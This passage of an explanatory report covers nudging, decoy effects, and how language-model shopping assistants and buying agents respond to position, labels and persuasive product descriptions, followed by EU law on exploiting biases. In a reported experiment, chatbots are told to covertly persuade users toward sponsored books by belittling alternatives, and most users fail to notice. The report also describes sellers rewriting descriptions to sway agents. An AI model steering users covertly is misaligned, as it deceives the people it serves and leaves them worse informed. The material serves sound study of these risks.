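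The second experiment compared 122 people who described themselves as addicted to TikTok with 113 who didn't. The two groups showed no clear difference in wanting. The researchers then removed the app's colour and sound, which greatly reduced people's enjoyment. If self-described addicts had lost control as drug users do, they should have kept working for the less enjoyable version. Gunschera and colleagues report no such insensitivity in this group.

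These results are limited evidence against a close resemblance to drug addiction. Removing colour and sound didn't change the measure of wanting across the participants as a whole, although they liked the app much less. A measure that doesn't respond to such a large change may also miss differences between people. The comparison between the groups was inconclusive, because the data were only one and a half times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Nobody varied infinite scroll, autoplay or the unpredictability of the videos, so the experiments can't show what each of these features does.

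The first experiment fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model better than the theory of addiction. People were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix but enjoyed it less, so their effort was a poor guide to how much they benefited. This mismatch could be harmful even if none of them was addicted. However, enjoyment at the time isn't the same as considered judgement, since someone may enjoy a clip less than a film but be glad it took only a minute.

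Critics of the EU's approach focus on the word "addictive". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, objected to the term in response to a proposed law that would let people switch off features described this way. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a made-up category, says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and asks whether a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use would also cover books and television. ITIF is right that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, as Gunschera and colleagues also note. But the duty in the Digital Services Act concerns risks to wellbeing, and a feed that regularly keeps teenagers awake could harm them even if their use doesn't meet the definition of a disorder. A novel can also keep them awake, but unlike TikTok, it doesn't send notifications or change what comes next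 based on how long they spent on the previous part.

An experiment on a real feed could test the slot-machine argument. Two groups would see videos of the same average quality, with one in five from each person's favourites. The first group would see a favourite every fifth video, while the second would see them at random intervals. If the second group scrolled for longer, unpredictability would be the likely cause. To learn whether the extra scrolling was compulsive, the researchers could ask everyone beforehand how long they meant to watch and compare how far each group overshot.

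## Healthier recipes: using biases for the user's benefit

Food offers the strongest case for recommendations that benefit both the user and the site, because researchers can measure the user's benefit without counting clicks. They can look up how much fat a recipe contains, and many people want to eat less fat. A recipe site that helped them do so could keep its audience as long as the dishes still appealed to them.

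Elsweiler, Trattner and Harvey (2017), in *Exploiting Food Choice Biases for Healthier Recipe Recommendation*, note that common recommendation algorithms suggest recipes that are less healthy, on average, than the ones users rate highly. They tried to reverse this with a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing prices much.

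### Similar dishes with less fat

Elsweiler and colleagues collected 242,113 recipes from Allrecipes.com and kept the 58,263 that had full nutrition data. They scored each pair of recipes for similarity from 0 to 1, based on how much of each ingredient they contained. Pairs that scored at least 0.8 were close matches, such as two versions of French onion soup, and a recipe had 116 of these matches on average. Within these pairs, fat content was almost unrelated to users' ratings (a correlation of 0.03), so a site could often find a lower-fat substitute that people liked just as much.

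The researchers then showed students pairs of similar recipes in which one had at least twice as much fat as the other. The 107 students who saw only titles and photos correctly identified the fattier recipe 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Another 111 students also saw the ingredients and identified it 56.7% of the time. Some photos were misleading. One fatty dish appeared with vegetables that weren't in the recipe, and a baked chicken dish looked deep-fried. Although the students could hardly tell which recipe had more fat, on average they preferred the fattier one.

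Elsweiler and colleagues trained models to predict these preferences from the recipes' titles, photos, ingredients, nutrition and popularity. They described each photo with only five simple measures, such as brightness, contrast and colourfulness. The best models correctly predicted 64% of choices in the first group and 66% in the second.

This probably overstates how well the models would do with new recipes. The first group made 1,102 choices among only 50 pairs, so a model could learn how other students had chosen from the same pair. Photos, nutrition and popularity each gave an accuracy of about 64%, which would make sense if any one of them was enough to recognise the pair. In a harder test, models trained on Allrecipes ratings predicted the students' choices correctly 53% to 60% of the time, using the ten most informative features.

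### Steering people to the lower-fat recipe

For the final study, the researchers selected 50 pairs of recipes that differed widely in fat and for which a model trained on the website's ratings predicted that people would prefer the lower-fat option. They did not change the recipes or photos. The 138 participants chose the lower-fat recipe 62.2% of the time overall, 65.2% for pairs selected using photos alone and 59.3% for pairs selected using the ten features.

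The study had no comparison group choosing from ordinary pairs, so its result can only be compared with chance (50%), not with what these people would otherwise have chosen. The lower-fat recipe in a pair typically had about 8.4 grams less fat per 100 grams of food. For an average portion, Elsweiler and colleagues put this difference at 16.1% of the recommended daily limit, but only someone who switches recipes saves that much. People chose the lower-fat recipe 12 more times in 100 than they would have by chance, so the average saving was about 2% of the daily limit per choice. It would be somewhat larger if people would otherwise have favoured the fattier dish, as the students did.

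Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have been happy with their choices and may never have cooked the dishes. The models also didn't account for personal tastes, so vegetarians sometimes had to choose between two meat dishes. The researchers measured only fat, and a low-fat meal isn't necessarily healthy.

The method also affects which alternatives people see. Suppose a site wants to promote a baked chicken dish with a bright photo. It can show the dish beside one of two fattier chicken recipes, one with an equally bright photo and one with a dull photo. The method will choose the recipe with the dull photo, although a photo's brightness doesn't indicate how the dish will taste. Neither recipe in this pair dominates the other, so this isn't a decoy effect, but the site has still picked a weak alternative to make the baked dish more appealing. A site paid by a cheese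 producer could use the same model to steer people towards the fattier dish.

In *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness*, Starke, Willemsen and Trattner (2021) also found that people tended to choose a healthier recipe when it had an attractive photo or was at the top of the results.

*Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices* (Jesse and Jannach, 2021) tested several nudges on 225 people and found that preselecting a recipe did not reliably work alone, but worked across food categories when combined with information about other people's choices. In closely related experiments, people chose the promoted recipe 60% of the time with this combination and about 21% of the time without it, and were no less satisfied with their choices. However, the promoted recipe was selected by its position on the page, second of six, rather than by how healthy it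 was, and the claim that at least 90% of other people liked it was invented. These results show that the combination can steer people, but not that it improves their diet or would work with real figures.

### A decoy apple

In *Mining Behavioral Economics to Design Persuasive Technology for Healthy Choices*, Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi (2011) tried a decoy on a website for ordering snacks. They recruited 100 passers-by in university buildings and gave each person the snack they ordered. In the decoy version, the first two snacks were always a large Fuji apple and a smaller apple of another variety.

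| Version of the website | Chose a healthy snack |
|---|---|
| All snacks on one page | 42% |
| Large apple and smaller apple listed first | 47% |
| Calorie figures, with healthy snacks marked in green | 20% |
| Healthy snacks on the first pages, the rest on later pages | 100% |
| The same, with an animated banner | 95% |

The difference between 42% and 47% was not statistically significant, but with about 20 people in each group, the test could reliably have detected only a rise of about 40 percentage points or more. It also counted all healthy snacks together, whereas a decoy should mainly lead more people to choose the large apple. People switching from a banana to the large apple would not have changed the result.

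Putting the healthy snacks first worked far better, though people had to click through to later pages to find a cookie. Lee and colleagues warn designers not to make an option so convenient that it is effectively the only one. People's stated reasons for their choices were similar in all versions, which suggests few realised how the layout influenced them. The calorie figures may even have backfired, although the fall from 42% to 20% was only marginally significant.

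### What researchers had tested

The review *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) lists 87 nudging mechanisms, only 18 of which researchers had studied in connection with recommenders. They had studied defaults and visual highlighting the most. The 18 also included decoys, warnings, item order and goal reminders. Some had appeared only in mathematical models or conceptual proposals.

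The other 69 included several common sales techniques, such as limited-time offers and appeals to loss aversion. They also included mechanisms that could help people decide for themselves, such as explaining an option or presenting several viewpoints.

Eight of the 11 studies that measured behaviour found that at least one nudge worked. Decoys had influenced choices in Teppan and Felfernig's investment experiment but not in the snack experiment. Another study offered shoppers in an experimental online supermarket lower-calorie alternatives, but the calories per gram of the food they bought did not change significantly. Only two papers, both by the same researchers, looked at long-term effects.

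Jesse and Jannach found no study in which researchers had asked participants whether they felt manipulated. They recommend always checking this, because a nudge, as originally defined, should benefit the person. On a strict reading of that definition, an airline that uses the same techniques to sell unnecessary extras is not nudging its customers. Calling a design a nudge therefore assumes that it benefits the user, which anyone claiming a win-win has to show.

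### Who sets the goal?

The recipe study applied the same goal, less fat, to everyone. A site could instead ask users what they want. If a user asks for lower-fat dinners on weekdays, she can check whether the recommendations meet that goal, and she can change it later.

The first experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests how such a goal might emerge. They offered 61 university staff and students an apple or a cookie on two successive days. On the second day, 33% of those who chose on the spot took an apple, compared with 65% of those who had chosen the day before. The researchers told a third group that they would bring apples unless people asked for cookies, and 85% chose apples. That group had also chosen more apples on the first day, so the default explains only part of the difference.

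Lee and colleagues concluded that planning worked only for people who already had healthy eating habits, while the default also influenced people who had chosen a cookie the day before. Planning may therefore have helped people act on a goal they already had, while the default may have given some people a new goal. People in both groups expected to enjoy their snack slightly less, but the difference was significant only for the default.

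Designers often assume they know a user's goal instead of asking. Chance, Gorlin and Dhar (2014) describe food nudges as "aligning behaviors with intentions". This is a reasonable description when someone wants to eat better but gives in to temptation. But a person trying to regain weight after an illness may have no intention of eating less fat. A designer who doesn't ask, to avoid bothering users, will assume the right goal for many of them but not all, and average fat content doesn't show which users have a different goal. In the Adobe researchers' example of an investor who sees her friends' portfolios, nobody asks about her goal either.

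Some goals mainly benefit other people. Elsweiler, Hauptmann and Trattner note that food production accounts for more than a quarter of greenhouse gas emissions, which is one reason for proposals to change people's diets. A user may reject the goal of cutting emissions, or accept it but think a recipe site shouldn't pursue it. It can also conflict with her health goal, since a lean beef stew may have less fat than a bean curry made with coconut milk but cause far more emissions.

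Steering people towards lower-emission meals may still be justified, but a site can't call this win-win by counting the climate benefit as a benefit to the user. A government that taxes sugary drinks has to defend the tax in public, and voters can get rid of it, whereas users can't contest a goal that a site has never announced.

### Telling people about the nudge

Even if a user has chosen the goal, a site can influence her covertly by hiding its methods. Lee and colleagues suspected that designs requiring no conscious effort may work best. If so, telling users about a design would make it less effective, but experiments on defaults suggest that it doesn't.

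In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the medical treatments a person would want if too ill to say so. The researchers told some people beforehand that the form had default answers, and told others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices. A recipe site might therefore be able to tell users that it has preselected a dish and still influence what they choose.

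Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, tested fuller disclosure in a laboratory experiment. A default amount increased people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Telling them that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly change its effect. This supports a design that discloses its goal as well as its method, though a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a small loss of effectiveness.

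Both experiments tested defaults, and their results may not apply to other methods. Lee and colleagues suggest that defaults work because people avoid effort, treat the default as a recommendation and assume that it is popular. Disclosure doesn't make switching easier, and may make the recommendation more explicit. The table shows what disclosure might change for four methods, but these experiments support only the first row.

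| Method | What remains after disclosure | What disclosure could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The effort of switching, and the apparent recommendation | Little, if people trust the site |
| Attractive photo | The dish still looks good | Trust that the site chose the alternatives fairly |
| Invented popularity figure | Nothing that counts as evidence | The whole message |
| Decoy | The target still beats the decoy | The sense that this is a reason to prefer the target to its competitor |

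If a decoy works by giving the traveller an easy reason to choose B, labelling it "we added this to make B look better" should weaken it, because she would see that B's advantage over D doesn't make B better than A. She might also trust the site less, as people did when they saw decoys in personalised film lists. But if the decoy has already changed how large the differences between A and B seem to her, knowing about it may not undo that. Testing this would require an experiment that discloses a decoy rather than a default.

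Open recommendations avoid the problem. *Relational Appliances* (2026) describes a randomised study in which a robot in a refrigerator recommended healthy snacks. Participants found the robot persuasive, and most said they had become more aware of their snack choices. These are self-reports, though, and people can feel persuaded without eating differently.

### Displays that weaken a decoy

A decoy effect can occur even when options are shown visually. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization*, Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2017) tested scatterplots in which each option is a point positioned by its two attributes. They found decoy effects similar to those in a table of numbers, and the effects persisted with larger sets of options. In contrast, the decoy had no clear effect when Frederick and colleagues displayed gambles as shaded wheels.

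In *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2019) argue that teaching people about their biases usually has little success, and they tried changing the display instead. They first highlighted the best options. This weakened the decoy effect but did not remove it, which suggests that a label on the decoy might not remove it either. They then had people delete dominated options from the plot themselves, which reduced the effect much more.

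For someone choosing a flight, this could be a button that hides every flight that is both slower and more expensive than another. The button would leave the decision to the traveller, who may want to keep flight D because it leaves at a better time. An algorithm that removes decoys before anyone sees them doesn't allow that choice. A shop that profits from decoys has little reason to offer such a button. A recipe site could offer one that hides dishes that both take longer to cook and contain more fat than another on the list. If its users had asked for quick, low-fat meals, the site would lose little by doing so.

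## Language models as shopping assistants and buying agents

A traveller who doesn't want to compare flights herself can ask a chatbot to do it. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Some can also operate websites. A language model can affect a purchase in three ways. It can recommend products to a person, who then decides. It can recommend a product more often because the seller worded the description to have that effect. Or it can work as a buying agent, which chooses and orders on the person's behalf. An agent could in principle discard flight D before the traveller saw it, but only if decoys and sales language don't influence the agent too.

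### The decoy effect in language models

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted the 1982 decoy experiment to language models. They wrote questions about frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, and gave each option a price and a quality rating. One question offered a $130 phone rated 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. Other versions added a decoy for one of the two options. The researchers put 432 questions without a decoy and 5,184 with one to each model, using every possible order of the options. They then calculated a bias score:

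score = (target's share with the decoy) − (target's share without it)

A positive score violates regularity.

| Model | Decoy favours the expensive option | Decoy favours the cheap option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.38 | 0.05 |

A decoy for the expensive option made GPT-4 choose that option 38 percentage points more often, about four times the average increase among the students in 1982. A decoy for the cheap option had no significant effect on GPT-4.

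Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B Instruct are instruction-tuned versions of T5 and Mistral 7B, meaning they were trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that this tuning tends to amplify biases. Their evidence is less clear for decoys, where tuning raised some scores and lowered one, than for the other biases they tested.

The negative scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 nearly always picked the last option. Across all orders, a model that always does this chooses the target in half of the two-option questions and a third of the three-option questions, which gives a score of −0.17 even if the decoy has no influence. A model that picked at random would get the same score. Flan-T5 nearly always chose the expensive option when there was no decoy, so that option's share could hardly rise. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy,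 Flan-T5 sometimes chose it.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the later evidence on decoys is mixed. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev sorted texts into categories, and the researchers added further categories to the list. Every addition changed the odds between the original options, so Jev violated the independence rule. But an added category that resembled the wrong answer drew probability away from that answer, raising the odds of the correct one by about 10%. A decoy effect would have shifted the odds toward the wrong answer, so Jev behaved more like shoppers who switch from a product to a similar new one.

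Categories have no price or quality, so this result may not apply to shopping. A better test would give a current buying agent real product pages, with and without a dominated product, listing the products in every order. It would also need unfamiliar products, because the classic experiments may be in a model's training data. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took this precaution when it tested decoys on models that imitate individual consumers.

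### Descriptions written to sway a model

A seller usually can't add a decoy to a marketplace's results, but can rewrite its own product description. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested how such changes affect a model's recommendations. They gave each model a list of ten invented products, such as coffee machines or cameras, and asked for suggestions. In one version, a product's description contained a cue that marketers use on people, such as a claim that many customers had bought it. They shuffled the list and repeated each test 100 times.

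The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and three sizes of Meta's Llama. Four types of cue had fairly consistent effects. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often a model recommended a product, as a range across the models.

| Cue in the description | Coffee machines | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity with other buyers | +10 to +20 | +14 to +22 |
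| A discount | +10 to +37 | +18 to +22 |
| Limited stock | −14 to −22 | −17 to −23 |
| Exclusivity | −24 to −30 | −16 to −46 |

These averages include only products whose recommendation rate changed significantly, so they overstate the typical effect. For example, the popularity cue significantly changed the rate for four of the ten coffee machines with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cues based on authority, storytelling and decoys had mixed effects. The decoy cue raised the rate for some cameras by 13 points with Mistral Large 2 and lowered it for others by 19 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This cue changed only a description and did not add an inferior product to the list.

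The popularity cue also worked on real laptop listings from Amazon. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised the recommendation rates of three laptops from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%.

Some of these responses are reasonable. If 10,000 people really have bought a coffee machine, that is some evidence that it works. The discount result is harder to defend, because advertising a discount (about 26% on average) without lowering the price helped more products than halving the price did. Filandrianos and colleagues also told the models to act as unbiased recommenders and focus on product features, but the cues still had an effect, even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned step by step before answering.

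### What buying agents choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to study agents that make the buying decision themselves. Each agent saw a page with eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They used a logit model to separate the effects of these features on the agents' choices.

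An agent that ignored position would choose each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply very different rates.

| Agent | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

All three agents favoured the top row, but no column was best for all of them. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. An earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had preferred the bottom row, so a model update can redirect sales even if sellers change nothing.

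Labels also affected the agents' choices. If an agent would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label would lower that to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label would raise it to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% respectively. "Overall Pick" is the shop's own endorsement, so a shop could use it to steer agents towards its most profitable products. A label saying that few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose the product.

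Allouah and colleagues also tested whether agents recognise dominance. They showed the agents products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper product about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating 29% of the time, and the older GPT-4o missed it 72% of the time. Agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. But decoys are often only slightly worse than their targets, so an agent that overlooks small differences can't reliably remove decoys.

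*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 models and people chose between two products in an online shop. Some products carried an added sentence, such as a recommendation from a review site. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added sentence | Added sentence, same rating and price |
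|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| 30 people | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased and much more susceptible than people. This goes too far, because a good buying agent should respond to price and ratings, and the people may have paid less attention. The added sentences included an offer of two products for the price of one, which a careful shopper would want to know about. When two products have the same rating and price, an agent has little else to base its choice on. If it always used the added sentence to break ties, its choices would shift by 50 percentage points without leaving its user worse off.

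### How much more an agent will pay

To find out what a cue costs the buyer, one has to see how far the agent will follow it when the price rises. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two products with the same rating, reviews and specifications, one of which carried an extra sentence. They then raised that product's price in steps. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product at a premium of g, then:

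price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

The table shows the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones, averaged over both display orders.

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim of popularity | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Limited stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Share of buyers who keep the product, against the share who return the other | 72% | 22.3% |

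The popularity claim is worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones, while the neutral fact only breaks a tie, although the two look equally powerful at equal prices. The last row is the clearest evidence of a bias. If nine in ten buyers keep one product and one in ten returns the other, both products are kept equally often, but GPT-4o would choose the one with the positive wording even if it cost up to about $29 more.

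Other models had different weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B and Jev showed no preference for the positive wording. An expert recommendation was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o but only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet and 1.5% to Jev. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Nova Micro, a small model from Amazon, bought the more expensive one 44% of the time. The study appeared in October 2026 but mostly covered older models, and it tested each cue on only 12 product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines.

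Buecheler and colleagues also estimated that the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that responded strongly to price. This seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues, who found that for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. The two studies used different models and layouts, and also different kinds of product choice. A higher price is an obvious reason to reject one of two otherwise identical products, but price counts for less among eight products that differ in brand, design and reviews, so position can outweigh a large price difference. Agents may therefore waste the most money when products are hard to compare, which is also when people most want to delegate the purchase.

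### Assistants that steer people

When a person makes the final choice, the risk is that the assistant influences her. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss two products with a GPT-4 shopping assistant and then make a hypothetical purchase. The researchers had told the assistant to ask about the participants' preferences and subtly promote one product without lying.

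About 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one. This figure compares steering toward one product with steering toward the other, so if both worked equally well, each would shift choices by about 18 points from an unsteered baseline. In a survey, 39% of participants had not noticed any steering. The effect was weaker but still significant among those who had.

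Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger and more realistic test. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the displayed books were randomly designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) or two Chinese ones (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

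| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

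Choosing at random would give about 20%, so the search page had little or no effect. The chatbot format alone made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade caused the large shift. Only 22% of participants in that version reported any bias, and the figure fell to 15% when the chatbot hid its aim. The accuracy score counts everyone who reported no bias as zero.

The chatbots persuaded people partly by making the alternatives look worse. They described the other books more briefly and with far more caveats. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this more, but this is only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the tactics. Like a decoy, these descriptions could make a sponsored book more attractive without changing it, but the chatbots directly lowered the appeal of the other books.

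The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The researchers also tested the labels two weeks later with different participants, which makes the comparison less reliable. More than half of the people told about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

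Each participant could exchange the book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion created real conviction, but conviction created by one-sided descriptions doesn't show that the book suited the reader better than one the chatbot had played down. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion versions. That is roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest. On the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

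### Could an agent protect its user from decoys?

For the three flights in the earlier example, the protection is simple. A traveller tells her agent that an hour is worth 25 euros to her. The agent adds the value of the time each flight takes to its price, finds that B has the lowest total, and books it whether or not D is on the list. An ordinary program can do this calculation without favouring the top row. The language model would only have to turn the traveller's wishes into numbers and read the prices and times from the page.

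Stating a preference changes what agents do. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, such recommendations almost stopped affecting the models' choices. But the models tended to let a stated preference override other considerations instead of weighing it against them. When told that a user had a tight budget, they largely ignored everything else, so a traveller might end up on a 16-hour flight to save 10 euros.

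The harder problem is that decoys mainly influence travellers who have no settled value for their time, and who therefore can't tell the agent what an hour is worth to them. The agent could help such a traveller form a view by asking whether she would pay 60 euros to save four hours. If it instead showed her A, B and D and asked which she liked, the decoy could affect her answer, and the agent would then apply that answer to every later booking.

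A developer could reduce the agent's own biases by shuffling the list several times and removing sellers' descriptions and shop labels before the model reads the page. If the choice changed with the order, the agent could show the user both products instead of buying one. Removing the descriptions and labels would also remove some useful information, such as a genuine discount. If the descriptions stay in, a sentence that sways a popular model could affect millions of purchases, because many agents may run on that model. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite product descriptions for a seller without inventing features. A single attempt raised the product's average market share by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent, although three quarters of the individual tests showed no significant change. A seller could also train a program against a copy of the agent's model,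 much as Dezfouli and colleagues trained theirs against a model of people's choices.

None of these measures helps if the agent's provider earns a commission on the agent's purchases. In the book experiment, the same models described sponsored books no differently from other books until they were instructed to persuade. Users can't see those instructions, and most participants didn't notice their effect. An auditor with access to the system could swap the commissions on two similar products and repeat the same request many times to check whether the agent favours whichever product carries the higher commission.

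## What European law says about exploiting biases

Suppose an online shop sells three laptops, with invented prices and battery lives.

| Laptop | Price | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 euros | 8 hours |
| B | 700 euros | 14 hours |
| D | 720 euros | 13 hours |

Suppose a shop earns most on laptop B. When a customer looks at laptops, the recommender places a decoy, D, beside B because a model trained on her past visits predicts that this will lead her to choose B over laptop A. D is a genuine product in stock at its usual price, and everything on the page is true. No EU law mentions decoys by name, so whether the shop may do this depends on general rules about manipulation and unfairness, which apply to different companies and require different proof.

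### Platform interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article probably doesn't apply to the laptop page, although its wording could easily describe it. The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta concern a different duty, to assess and reduce systemic risks.

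An online platform publishes other people's material, such as their posts or offers. A marketplace is a platform, but a shop that sells only its own stock isn't, and small companies are exempt. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that even for a marketplace, Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Placing D to sell B is a commercial practice aimed at a consumer, so the directive covers it. A lawyer could argue that "covered" means only what the directive prohibits. Article 25 would then still apply to a decoy that the directive allows, but the exception would have little purpose.

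A few of the largest platforms also have duties under the Digital Markets Act, which bans them from ranking their own products more favourably than competitors' products. The ban would matter if B were the platform's own brand. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) concludes that this law limits how such platforms design their recommenders but doesn't regulate their power to steer choices as such.

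### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025, and it covers shops as well as platforms. The shop's recommender is an AI system under the Act, because it infers from data which recommendations to make. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits the use of such a system when four conditions are met:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
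2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The customer can see D, so the technique is hardly subliminal, but it could still be manipulative. The Act's preamble describes manipulative techniques as ones that people are not aware of, or are aware of but cannot control or resist. This description is broader than the philosophical account that treats secrecy as essential, and it could cover a decoy that works even when it is labelled. The word "purposefully" fits a model that engineers built to find customers who respond to decoys. It applies less clearly to a bandit algorithm that arrived at the same page by trial and error, although the preamble adds that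 a company need not have intended the harm.

The shop's best defence is the fourth condition, which concerns harm. The customer pays 200 euros more but gets a laptop that runs for six more hours. The preamble refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on people's health or financial interests, including harm that accumulates over time. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. A single purchase of a more expensive laptop would rarely be enough. A decoy that led someone to take out a loan she couldn't repay might be, even though the technique would be the same.

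Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It applies even without a manipulative technique, but only if there is significant harm. Being easily swayed by decoys isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities. The shop would be at greater risk if its model had learned that customers in debt respond most to D and the shop showed D mainly to them. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

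Under the AI Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. An authority would therefore have to check whether consumer law allows the decoy before finding that it breaches the Act.

### Consumer law and the average customer

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to every trader who deals with consumers, online or offline. It doesn't require proof of harm. The usual test is whether a practice causes, or is likely to cause, a consumer to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the Commission's proposed restatement of the main tests.

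A misleading action contains false information, or deceives people about certain features of the product even if the information is accurate. The page doesn't deceive the customer about any laptop's price or battery life. That would change if the shop labelled B "best value" after comparing it only with D.

A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs. Since 2022, a marketplace that lets people search the offers of different sellers has had to explain the main parameters behind its ranking. If one of these is how strongly each customer is likely to respond to a comparison, leaving it out could be a misleading omission. But the marketplace might satisfy the rule by saying that the ranking reflects "relevance and your past behaviour", without telling her anything about D. A shop that sells only its own laptops does not have this duty.

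Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure, and showing a third laptop as a decoy does not put pressure on the buyer.

That leaves the general clause, which requires that the practice fall short of professional diligence, the care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader. The practice must also materially distort the behaviour of the average consumer it reaches, or of the average member of the group the trader targets.

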